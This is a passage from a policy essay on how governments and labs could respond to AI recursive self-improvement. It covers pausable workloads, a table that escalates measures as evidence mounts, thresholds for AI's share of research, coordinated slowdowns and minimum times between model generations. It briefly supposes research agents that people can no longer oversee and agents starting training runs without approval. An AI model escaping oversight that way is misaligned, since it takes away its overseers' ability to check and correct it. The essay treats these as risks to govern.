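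Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They suggest that governments work out with labs and data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads, which would be much less disruptive than shutting down a whole site that also serves customers. They also suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, written emergency plans, and war games to practise the decisions.

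These ideas could fit together as a series of steps, with more expensive measures requiring better evidence:

| Evidence | Step agreed beforehand | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use well above trend | The lab explains it within days | Staff time |
| AI's share of research passes a set level | Monthly reports, and assessors inside the lab | Some risk to trade secrets |
| Assessors confirm that progress is faster than an agreed pace | A temporary limit on further capability gains | Delayed products |
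| People can no longer oversee the research agents | Operators pause those agents and their experiments | Up to about $500 million a week at Anthropic's size |

Choosing the levels is difficult when the technology moves this fast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The closest measure for Anthropic is the share of R&D work that AI did with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If it followed a typical S-shaped curve through those two points, it would have passed 50 percent by about mid-October. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and Anthropic's measure may not match the one Sarma and colleagues had in mind. But a threshold that seemed far off at the start of the year could have been out of date before any government adopted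 it.

A threshold for AI's share of the work could also catch ordinary automation that isn't leading to an explosion. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and AI need stronger safeguards. Rules about these arrangements, such as whether agents may start a large training run without approval, have a practical advantage because an assessor can check an arrangement on the day it changes, without waiting months for a trend.

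No lab wants to slow down alone, and Anthropic has called for labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Labs would find it easier to agree in advance than during an acceleration, when the leading lab would have the most to lose by stopping.

Governments could also require a minimum time between generations of AI. Ord lists speed limits and enforced pauses at set capability levels among the possible restrictions. A minimum time would rule out growth towards infinity, but not very rapid growth. If each improvement has to wait three months before it can help with research, the total number of doublings in Li and colleagues' model eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. But assessors would have three months to examine each new system before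 it could help build the next one. The rule would also have to cover updates to existing models, because a lab can improve an existing model much faster than it can train a new one.
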